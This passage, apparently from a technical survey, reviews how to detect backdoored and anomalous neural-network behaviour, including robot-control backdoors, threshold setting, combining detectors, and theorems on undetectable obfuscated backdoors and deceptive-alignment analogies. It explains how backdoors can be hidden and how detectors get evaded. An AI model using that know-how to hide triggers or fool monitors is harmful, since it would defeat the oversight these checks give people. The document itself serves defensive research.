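- DropVLA makes it open its gripper when the instruction contains "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image.

GoBA is the hardest case in principle, because reaching for a box and lifting it are normal movements. Only the goal is wrong.

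The detector has two parts. The *input branch* scores how poorly the model's internal representation of the current image and instruction fits the pattern of normal runs, given the previous one. The *layer branch* predicts how one layer will change the representation it receives and uses the prediction error as its score. If H_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ, the quantity it predicts is

(H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ,

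where σ_ℓ is the usual size of the change at that layer. The layer branch is closer to a mechanism-based method because it examines a step in the model's computation, but it doesn't check whether that step affects the robot's movements. An alarm from either branch at any point flags the whole run.

The researchers also fitted a version to normal runs of all the tasks, which shows how much each branch depends on familiarity. The table gives the percentage of triggered runs that each branch detected.

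| Backdoor | Input branch, familiar tasks | Input branch, new tasks | Layer branch, familiar tasks | Layer branch, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GoBA | 95.4 | 0.57 | 88.8 | 83.43 |
| DropVLA | 100 | 15.2 | 72 | 73.6 |

On familiar tasks, the input branch was at least as good as the layer branch for every backdoor. On new tasks, it missed almost all the GoBA runs, while the layer branch performed almost as well as before. This may be because a new task changes the model's input more than it changes how one layer transforms its own input. Using both branches, the detector caught 100, 83.43 and 73.6 per cent of triggered runs on new tasks and wrongly flagged 0.57, 8.57 and 0 per cent of normal ones.

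Several of the ten other detectors in the comparison reacted mainly to the new tasks. In the GoBA test, LogpZO, which scores camera images and the robot's state, flagged 41.43 per cent of normal runs and 0.29 per cent of triggered ones. Its AUROC was 0.138, compared with 0.985 when it had normal runs from every task. TrustVLA, which was designed for this kind of robot, flagged 50.86 per cent of normal runs and 18 per cent of triggered ones.

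STRIP measures how much the model's output varies when its input is disturbed. In the GoBA test, its AUROC was about the same on new tasks (0.940) as on familiar ones (0.949), but at the chosen thresholds the share of triggered runs it caught fell from 80.4 per cent on familiar tasks to 4 per cent on new ones. The problem was the threshold, so a detector can still rank inputs well under drift but fail to raise useful alarms.

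The researchers also tested GoBA on a real robot arm. They fitted their detector on normal runs from two tasks and tested it on two other tasks, where it caught every triggered run with no false alarms. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's state did equally well, so this test doesn't show that examining the layers was necessary.

The layer branch's results on new tasks also depend on an earlier detection. On new tasks, the detector monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers. To choose the pair, it first catches a suspicious run on a familiar task using the input branch and confirms it from unusually large prediction errors. It then selects the pair with the largest excess error in that run. No person has to label the run as malicious, but the choice still uses information from an attack. The figure of 83.43 per cent therefore applies to a detector that has already caught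 the backdoor once on a familiar task. The published comparisons don't include a pair chosen from normal runs alone, so they don't show how well the detector would do if the first attack came during a new task.

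## Choosing the trusted examples, the threshold and the combination of detectors

A detector that ranks inputs well can still fail if its threshold is wrong, as STRIP did on unfamiliar robot tasks. Before running a detector, an operator has to choose which examples define normal behaviour, what score triggers an alarm and whether to use more than one detector.

### Trusted examples

Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs examples on which both the model's answers and its mechanisms are normal. Checking only the answers can miss abnormal mechanisms. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the trigger forces the answer "aeroplane", so an aeroplane photograph that contains the trigger gets the right label, possibly for the wrong reason. If that photograph enters the trusted set, the detector will treat the trigger as normal. Examples the operator collected are therefore safer than examples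 that came with the model.

The trusted set can be small. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended trigger, the class-based version of functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted pictures, five per class, and using more than 250 added little. But the method also used a separate sampling set of 2,500 normal pictures, so the operator would need 2,550 in total. At five per class, a classifier with a thousand classes would need 5,000 trusted pictures.

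The researchers then contaminated the trusted set of the same classifier. The table gives AUROCs for the simple average of the correlations and for the highest class average.

| Trusted set | Simple average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
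| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong noise on every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 |

The same trigger may harm the class-based score more because the contaminated pictures end up together. If 5 per cent of a trusted set of 2,500 is contaminated and the method groups pictures by the model's labels, all 125 contaminated pictures join about 240 genuine aeroplanes and make up a third of that group. In the simple average, they make up only 5 per cent of the pictures.

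The result for a different trigger is less reassuring than it looks, because the classifier had no backdoor for that trigger. The trigger came from another attack, WaNet, which warps an image slightly, so the classifier probably processed the pictures as slightly warped photographs. A harder test would use a model with two backdoors and put examples of one of them in the trusted set.

The noise, which simulates poor data collection, ruined the class-based score but not the simple average. The simple average is therefore the better choice for an operator whose trusted pictures come from a worse camera than the one in use.

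Adding recent inputs to the reference examples would keep them up to date, but nobody has checked those inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that update themselves this way. One type keeps a collection of suspected anomalies and adds the most anomalous-looking inputs from each batch. When a batch contains no anomalies, the detector adds unusual normal inputs. Similar normal inputs then get higher anomaly scores, so more of them enter the collection. In tests where at most 10 per cent of inputs were anomalies and these arrived in bursts, normal inputs came to make up more than 90 per cent of the collection. The average AUROC was 0.163 lower than without updating.

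AUROC fell less, by 0.026, for detectors that added normal-looking inputs to their normal examples. But the potential benefit was also small, because adding thousands of inputs that really were normal changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

Anomalies the operator has already caught and checked are more useful. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest raising the score of any new input whose losses vary with those of known anomalies.

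### Setting the threshold

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that an operator needs only normal examples to set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate. These examples should be separate from the trusted examples that inputs are compared with. In functional attribution, a trusted example correlates perfectly with itself, which raises its score. If a class has five trusted examples and one of them has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other four, its class average is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.68, while an equally normal new input gets 0.6. A threshold based on the trusted examples' own scores would flag too many new inputs. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem, since every stored example is its own nearest neighbour.

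Fifty examples may be enough to rank inputs well, but too few to set a threshold precisely. If the operator sets the threshold at the third-highest of 50 normal scores, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent. If the operator uses the 125th-highest of 2,500 normal scores, the rate should be between about 4 and 6 per cent.

The false-alarm rate also changes when the data drift. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so that 5 per cent of normal inputs exceed it. If the standard deviation grows by a quarter and the mean stays the same, the threshold is only 1.32 standard deviations above the mean, and 9.4 per cent of normal inputs exceed it.

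Across 96 combinations of data and model, Balachandran found that thresholds set on training data for a false positive rate of 10 per cent produced a rate of 19.4 per cent on normal test inputs. Thresholds set on held-out normal inputs from the test source produced 10.0 per cent. The excess false positives came mainly from a change in how much the features varied. Correcting the features' averages didn't help, but correcting both their averages and their spread removed about 75 per cent of the excess. This correction used information that an operator wouldn't have. An operator should therefore set the threshold on recent normal inputs that the model hasn't trained on.

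Lyons Keenan and colleagues also mention a threshold that follows the running statistics of incoming scores, for example by always flagging the highest-scoring 5 per cent of recent inputs. This works while nearly all recent inputs are normal. But if an attacker's triggered inputs make up 20 per cent of the total, this rule can catch at most a quarter of them.

More generally, Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can't always distinguish drift from an influx of anomalies. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 50 anomalies whose scores look exactly like those of the most unusual 10 per cent of normal inputs. There are 95 such normal inputs, so 145 inputs look alike. The same scores could also come from 1,000 normal inputs that have drifted, and a 10 per cent limit on false alarms would then allow the detector to flag only 100 of the 145. Because the scores are the same in both cases, the detector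 has to keep to that limit in both, so it can catch only 100/145, or 69 per cent, of the anomalies on average. Labelling some of the high-scoring inputs by hand would help to show which case applies.

### When anomalies are rare

Suppose 100 of a million inputs are anomalies, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It catches 95 anomalies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 999,900 inputs, which is 49,995. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 527. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of alarms that are real, called *precision*:

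precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

where p is the share of inputs that are anomalies, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

For half of the alarms to be real, there can be only 95 false ones among the 999,900 normal inputs. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0095 per cent, over 500 times lower than 5 per cent. A trusted set of 2,500 examples is too small to set a threshold for this rate. Even if the operator uses the highest of the 2,500 scores as the threshold, about one normal input in 2,500 will exceed it, or about 400 false alarms per million inputs.

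Raising the threshold makes a detector miss more anomalies. If normal and anomalous scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 95 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5 per cent has an AUROC of 0.99. If 100 in a million inputs are anomalous, raising that detector's threshold until half of its alarms are real would reduce the number it catches from 95 to about 21.

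The AUROC does not show this because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Rates below 0.0095 per cent cover less than a ten-thousandth of that range, so a detector's performance there can change its AUROC by at most 0.0001. The AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, estimates that with an AUROC of 0.70, about 70 per cent of "high-risk" flags are correct if half of the people assessed are later violent, but only about 10 per cent of flags are correct if 3 per cent of people are later violent.

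Testers should therefore compare detectors at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. This can change which detector they choose. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning agents, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false positive rate at 95 per cent detection for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, but not for the ninth.

The false positive rate an operator can accept depends on what an alarm leads to. At a rate of 5 per cent, people would have to review about 527 alarms per anomaly found. That may be worthwhile if a missed anomaly could be disastrous and a review takes seconds. Otherwise engineers may stop responding to alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that this can happen even when a monitor keeps to its intended false positive rate.

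### Computing time

Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed their method and several others on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres.

| Model | Detector | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | STRIP | 3 ms |
| Image classifier | TeCo | 64 ms |
| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 2,000 steps | 120 ms |
| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 250 steps | about 15 ms |
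| Gemma, 2 billion weights | Activation-based detectors | about 0.1 s |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 12 s |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 26 s |

Functional attribution is slow because it reruns the model on every input for each new setting of the weights. On the image classifier, detection was unstable with fewer than 100 settings but changed little beyond about 250. If about 250 settings were also enough for language models, detection on Gemma would take about 3 seconds per input instead of 12, but the researchers tried using fewer settings only on images.

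These times are averages over large batches, so they don't show how long a user would wait. The Gemma figure comes from processing 939 inputs together in 3 hours and 10 minutes. An operator could compute the changes to the weights once and store the results, because they don't depend on the new inputs. But a thousand copies of a model with two billion weights would take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Without stored copies, the method would have to repeat all the steps to check a single new input. Even the online version may therefore be too slow to check a reply before a user sees it.

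### Two-stage detection

Using functional attribution on a million Gemma inputs a day would keep about 139 of these processors busy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap activation-based detector on every input and using functional attribution only to check the inputs that it flags. If the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and passes on 5 per cent of inputs, the average time is

0.1 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.7 seconds,

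and about eight processors are enough.

The second stage also removes false alarms. In the example with 100 anomalies in a million inputs, suppose each stage catches 95 per cent of the anomalies it receives and flags 5 per cent of the normal inputs. The first stage passes on 95 anomalies and 49,995 normal inputs, and the second flags about 90 of those anomalies and 2,500 of those normal inputs. The share of flagged inputs that are anomalies rises from 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because the normal inputs that reach the second stage already looked unusual to the first. If the second stage flags 20 per cent of them, it raises about 10,000 false alarms instead of 2,500.

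The second stage cannot detect anything that the first stage misses, and a fast first stage can miss the anomalies for which the slower method is most useful. For example, functional attribution detected the contextual trigger almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, a first stage based on Mahalanobis distance that sends 5 per cent of normal prompts to the second stage would send only about 7 per cent of the triggered ones. Sending 20 per cent of normal prompts would raise this to about 26 per cent and increase the average time to 2.5 seconds.

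Two-stage systems can work well when the first stage is trained to detect known targets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a 2025 system for detecting misuse in which a detector that reads activations, and needs little compute, passes some cases to a language model. The system kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the activation detector alone. But its developers knew which kinds of misuse they wanted to catch, so this is weak evidence about how well such systems detect unknown anomalies.

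The first stage can pass on the inputs closest to the median score instead of those with the highest scores. The system in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does this and averages the scores of the two stages. This selection makes sense if about half of the inputs are of the kind the operator wants to find, because the uncertain cases are then near the median. If anomalies are rare, the median input is an ordinary one, and the second stage would process inputs that hardly need checking.

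### Combining scores

Running several detectors on every input avoids dependence on a single first stage. Suppose two detectors each catch 60 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent, and an input is flagged if either one raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent of anomalies. If they miss the same anomalies, the pair catches only 60 per cent. Either way, the pair's false positive rate can rise to 5 per cent, so the fair comparison is with a single detector set to a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

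EleutherAI tried two ways of combining activations with effects estimated by attribution patching on its quirky Mistral models. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 on activations alone. Joining the activations and effects into one list before computing the distance gave 0.850, and averaging two separate scores gave 0.843. Joining helped slightly on questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers, raising the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.869.

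This is surprising, because attribution was much better than activations at detecting anomalies in natural language inference. In the nine tasks compared earlier, choosing the better of activation distance and the strongest attribution score for each task would have averaged 0.927. But that choice requires labelled anomalies, and a plain average gives the weaker score the same weight as the stronger one. Joining the lists can let the activations dominate the distance, because a layer has thousands of activation values but only a few dozen attention heads.

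Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the AUROCs of the two types of detector across tasks and layers. This doesn't show whether the two detectors miss different inputs within a task, which is what matters when combining them.

Larger gains are possible with a score designed to add information that other scores lack. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, built one for near-OOD pictures on ImageNet. It finds the 16 internal directions that are most active for the predicted class and measures how far the picture lies from the class average along them, relative to the class's spread. To combine it with another score, they convert both to standard deviations from the mean on normal pictures and give the new score half the weight of the old one. They use the same weight throughout, so the operator doesn't need anomalies to set it.

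The combination raised AUROC on near OOD pictures in all 126 pairings of 18 detectors with seven classifiers. The average gain was between 0.031 and 0.078, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.017 to 0.049 for pairing two existing detectors. On far OOD pictures, the combination raised AUROC in most cases and never lowered it by more than about 0.018. Weak detectors gained the most, which inflates the averages. Normalised Mahalanobis distance, one of the strongest scores, gained 0.012 to 0.035 on near OOD pictures with the three main classifiers.

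A combination of detectors can have a higher AUROC without catching more anomalies at a usable threshold. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how easily a small change in the features would alter the answer and how much the output changes when the picture is flipped or cropped. The combined score gives more weight to whichever of the three is unusually high. For all four ImageNet classifiers, it had the highest average AUROC on adversarial examples among 16 detectors, at 0.62 to 0.72. The next table shows the percentage of adversarial examples caught at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

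| Classifier | Combined score | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 13.3 (flipping and cropping) |
| RegNet | 10.5 | 16.9 (energy) |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.4 | 8.3 (small changes) |
| Swin-T | 6.8 | 10.2 (small changes) |

Flagging 5 per cent of all inputs at random would catch 5 per cent of the adversarial examples, so some of these results are barely better than chance. The combination caught no more than the best single score on any classifier, even though each score caught between 2 and 9 per cent that the other two missed. Raising an alarm whenever any score exceeded its own threshold would catch all of those, but it could triple the false positive rate. The best single score differs between classifiers, so the combination's practical advantage is that an operator doesn't have to choose one in advance.

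Checking which inputs each detector misses is therefore a better way to choose a combination than adding as many detectors as possible. *How to spot outliers* (2026), a study of errors in banks' risk calculations, found that averaging all available methods with equal weights improved little on the best single method. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that two detectors of AI-generated images with the same architecture were the least diverse pair in its system. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend combining functional attribution with activation-based detectors, but didn't test such a combination.

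Combining scores also does not stop an attacker who knows all of them. Gursoy and Mansard altered pictures to both fool the classifier and lower the combined score, changing each colour value by at most 4 of its 255 levels. With the best balance between the two aims, 86 to 99 per cent of the pictures, depending on the classifier, got a wrong label and escaped detection at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

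## Checking a claimed result against what theory allows

Readers can use theorems about detection to judge some published results without rerunning the experiments. If a claim implies something that a theorem rules out, or something far beyond what anyone has achieved, the test behind the claim was probably too easy.

### Adversarial examples: a reliable detector gives a robust classifier

A detector only has to notice that a picture has been altered, not classify it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this makes detection easier by at most a factor of two in the size of the change, if computing time doesn't matter.

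The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is reliable on a picture x within distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. A second classifier, which never rejects, can use this system to label a possibly altered picture z:

1. If the system accepts z, return its label.
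2. If it rejects z, search the pictures within ε/2 of z for any that the system accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

This classifier is correct on every z within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts z, its label is correct because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find something, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different picture z′ first, but z′ is at most ε/2 from z and z is at most ε/2 from x, so z′ is at most ε from x and its label is correct too.

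Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be used to build a detector, which rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by ε to reach z, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it labels z incorrectly, the two labels differ and the detector rejects z.

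The proof assumes that the distance between images satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This holds when distance is the largest change to any colour value, but not when it is the number of adjacent pixels changed, the usual measure of a patch. The theorem therefore doesn't cover detectors of adversarial patches.

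A reader can apply the theorem to a published detector by adding its false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's error rate on clean pictures. The sum is the largest share of pictures on which the system can be unreliable. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 detector catches 95 per cent of attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of clean pictures. If the tested attacks are as strong as any within that limit, the system is reliable on at least 85 per cent of pictures. The theorem then gives a classifier that is correct on 85 per cent of pictures under any attack of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best result without extra training data was about 79 per cent. Anyone applying the test today should use the current record.

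Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Among those 12, the results for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81 per cent accuracy under attacks of up to 10/255, compared with 59 per cent for the best classifier. The neighbour-counting detector of Raghuram and colleagues, also among the 12, had error rates of 5, 19 and 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, which implied at least 56 per cent accuracy where the best classifier reached 10 per cent. The researchers' test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and published detectors have often failed against attackers who knew how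 they worked.

A claim that fails this test could still be true, because the constructed classifier may be too slow to use. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values can move by up to four levels either way, there are as many as 9^3,072 pictures to search. A fast, reliable detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust. Tramèr doubted such claims because nobody knew how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time. They seemed to be limited by data instead. Training against attacks, for example, already gave 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, but much less on new ones. The construction needs no more data than the detector does. This doubt is a judgement about the state of research, and it could change.

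Results from methods with a mathematical guarantee for each picture fit the theorem closely. The best such classifier Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and a detector with the same kind of guarantee reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

### OOD inputs: no detector works for every source

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when a detector that learns only from normal data can handle OOD sources it has never seen. They call detection *learnable* for a given collection of normal distributions and OOD sources if some training method, given enough normal data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error on all of them.

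OOD detection is not learnable in general when the normal and OOD distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs could have come from either. Suppose 20 per cent of normal pictures and 50 per cent of OOD pictures are too blurred to tell apart, and all the others are easy to classify. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, flagging the blurred pictures misclassifies 0.2(1 − α) of inputs, while accepting them misclassifies 0.5α. At α = 0.1, accepting is better (0.05 against 0.18). At α = 0.5, flagging is better (0.10 against 0.25). The training data contain no OOD pictures, so a detector can't learn from them which choice is better.

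Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on OOD inputs.

A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. If the normal and OOD distributions overlap, the left-hand side is above zero for any α between 0 and 1, so the condition fails.

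Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend this work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and show that the problem remains with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. Suppose half of the normal pictures are dark and half are bright. One OOD source produces only dark pictures that look like the normal dark ones, and another produces only bright pictures that look like the normal bright ones. A score that ranks dark pictures as more anomalous has an AUROC of 0.75 on the first source and 0.25 on the second. Reversing the score swaps these figures. The best score for each source reaches 0.75, but no single score averages more than 0.5 over the two.

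Even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, after any finite number of normal examples, a new point between them could still be normal or OOD. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection in this case is impossible in general for every type of detector, even if the number of examples can depend on the distribution. The table lists their results under additional assumptions. "Bounded" means that all normal inputs lie within a region of known maximum size.

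| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may depend on the distribution? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between normal and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| No overlap, and normal inputs fill a convex region with a continuous distribution | Yes | No, even if bounded |

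The second row corresponds to far OOD data, where nearest-neighbour distance works. Every stored example is normal, so an OOD input is more than τ away from all of them. With enough stored examples, almost every new normal input is within τ of at least one. A threshold of τ on the distance to the nearest example then separates the two groups.

The number of examples needed can be very large. Dividing each side of a square into ten gives 100 cells to cover, but doing the same in 20 dimensions gives 10^20. The gap must also exist in the space the detector measures. Li and colleagues' classifier left no such gap between dogs and cats because it gave them almost the same features, even though the pictures differ clearly.

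Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for when OOD detection is possible, assuming that inputs lie within a bounded region and that there are finitely many possible normal distributions. For each normal distribution, there must be one detector that does almost as well as possible on the normal inputs and on every OOD source that could accompany them. Whether detection is possible therefore depends on which OOD sources the operator wants to include. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near OOD detection open, because some near OOD data may overlap with normal data.

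These theorems rule out the claim that a detector will work on any OOD input, so a credible claim has to state which sources of OOD inputs it covers or what separates them from normal data. The theorems don't give a number to compare with a published AUROC, and a high score on six OOD datasets doesn't contradict them.

### Backdoors: a game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoor detection as a game. The models in the game output 0 or 1 and come from a known class, such as all networks of a certain size.

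1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest model f.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is. The defender can inspect the whole model and draw further ordinary inputs.

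The defender has a chance in this game only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose it could take two models that differ on a single input and use either as the honest one, so the defender couldn't tell which was backdoored. Real attackers do choose their triggers, and a photograph with a checkerboard added isn't a random draw from ordinary photographs, so a guarantee for the defender in this game doesn't automatically apply to real triggers. A proof that the defender loses is more worrying, because the attacker then wins even without choosing the trigger.

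With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that for neural networks this is similar to the number of weights. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, using this method:

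1. Draw about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs and label them with the suspect model.
2. Train a new model on them and record its answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model.

Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input that the backdoor changed, so most of the new models learn only the behaviour without the backdoor. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and the defender is right at least 98.5 per cent of the time. If ε is one in 10,000, each sample contains only 2,000 inputs and the proof no longer guarantees that the defender does better than guessing.

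Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because the attacker can choose d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, make them the only ordinary inputs and flip the label of one. The other labels then give no information about the flipped one.

### Backdoors that no fast method can find

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can learn the models in a class, then a fast version of the defence exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits.

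1. The honest model f uses a secret key to compute answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.
2. The attacker *punctures* the key at x*. The punctured key gives the same answers on all other inputs but no usable information about the answer on x*.
3. The backdoored model f* uses the punctured key, with the wrong answer for x* written into it.
4. The attacker obfuscates both models, rewriting them so that no fast method can distinguish two circuits that behave identically.

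The defender loses because a third model links f and f*. This model uses the punctured key but has the right answer for x* written in. It behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation a fast defender can't tell the two apart. It differs from f* only in the written-in answer, and a defender without the full key can't tell which answer is right. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f* either, even with a complete description of the model. With unlimited time, the defender could detect the same trigger, because f* differs from f on only one input.

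*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives a simpler result for defenders who can only query a model. If the function has no structure, seeing its outputs on some inputs doesn't help predict the others, so repairing the model can be as hard as learning the function from scratch.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction, though a trained network may well be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with the full key could detect the trigger easily, so information about how a model was made may help, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have it. The theorem rules out a fast detector that catches every possible backdoor, but a detector could still do well on the attacks in BackdoorBench, which don't use cryptography to hide.

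### Detecting a trigger from the computation

For some models, examining how the model computes its answer is much faster than training new models. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect the trigger by counting these checks.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any particular leaf that is k questions deep with probability 2^−k, so it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.001. Suppose also that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree. The trees give different answers on every input that reaches both of these leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees can differ on at most a fraction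 ε = 2^−40 of inputs, then a + b must be at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 20, without running the tree on any other input. This catches nearly every trigger and raises at most about one false alarm per thousand random inputs.

Looking for rare values in individual components is not always enough, however. Thomas Read found a logical formula that, for four input bits, is

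((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms side by side means "and". It gives the same answers as the simpler formula x₄x₃, except on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The longer versions follow the same pattern and also differ from the simple formula on only one input. With 30 bits, that is one input in about a billion. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of incoming values at least one time in eight. A detector that checks each gate separately would see nothing unusual on the trigger. If the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, one part of it becomes active for only about one random input in 540 million, which gives the trigger away.

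### When two reasons pass the same test

Finding the right description of a mechanism may be the hard part. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. To check whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail within a few tries, but composites called *Carmichael numbers* pass for every a.

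The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, so 561 passes. A prime n meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself and n − 1 divides n − 1.

A detector can have a very low error rate on randomly chosen cases and still fail on cases that someone selected because they pass. For example, someone who knew only the Fermat test might take passing it as the definition of a prime. This would rarely cause trouble with random numbers, since below a million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, which pass the test without being prime. But a search for numbers that pass and also have some other property that is rare among primes could turn up mostly Carmichael numbers. In ARC's analogy, passing the test is like sensors showing smiling human faces, and a Carmichael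 number is like a case where someone has tampered with the sensors to show them.

One of the better tests also examines square roots of 1. When the divisor is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is an extra square root of 1 for 561, which proves that 561 isn't prime. This check doesn't follow directly from the Fermat test, and a training process could produce the weaker test without producing the stronger one.

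When Christiano wrote the post, a known fast test could separate every pair of clearly different mechanisms he knew of. He still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a general theorem guarantees such a test and is strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. A fast test may also exist but be hard to find. Comparing each input with x* would quickly detect the obfuscated backdoor's trigger, but a defender has no fast way to work out x* from the model.

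### Which limits apply to mechanism-based detectors

Tramèr's proof uses only a detector's decisions, so it applies to functional attribution as much as to confidence or Mahalanobis distance. For adversarial examples, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report only AUROCs, which don't give the two error rates at any one threshold. Their figures also come from the offline version, whose decision on one image depends on the rest of the batch, whereas the theorem requires a fixed decision for each image. For both reasons, it is unclear what robust accuracy their results imply.

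Overlap between input distributions limits every detector that must identify which distribution an input came from, because identical inputs get identical scores. Overlap matters less if the aim is to find mechanistic anomalies. A model processes identical inputs in the same way, so if the mechanism behind its output is normal for one, it is normal for the other. But a finite trusted set still doesn't determine which unfamiliar mechanisms are harmless, just as finite normal data don't determine which unfamiliar inputs are harmless.

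The obfuscation theorem covers any fast method, including those that use gradients or vary the weights. The primality problem applies more specifically to mechanism-based detectors, because they depend on distinguishing the reasons behind a model's output. These detectors may have an advantage where a model's structure is not disguised, as the decision trees show, but Christiano and colleagues know of few such examples. They don't know, for instance, whether a fast defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of gates.
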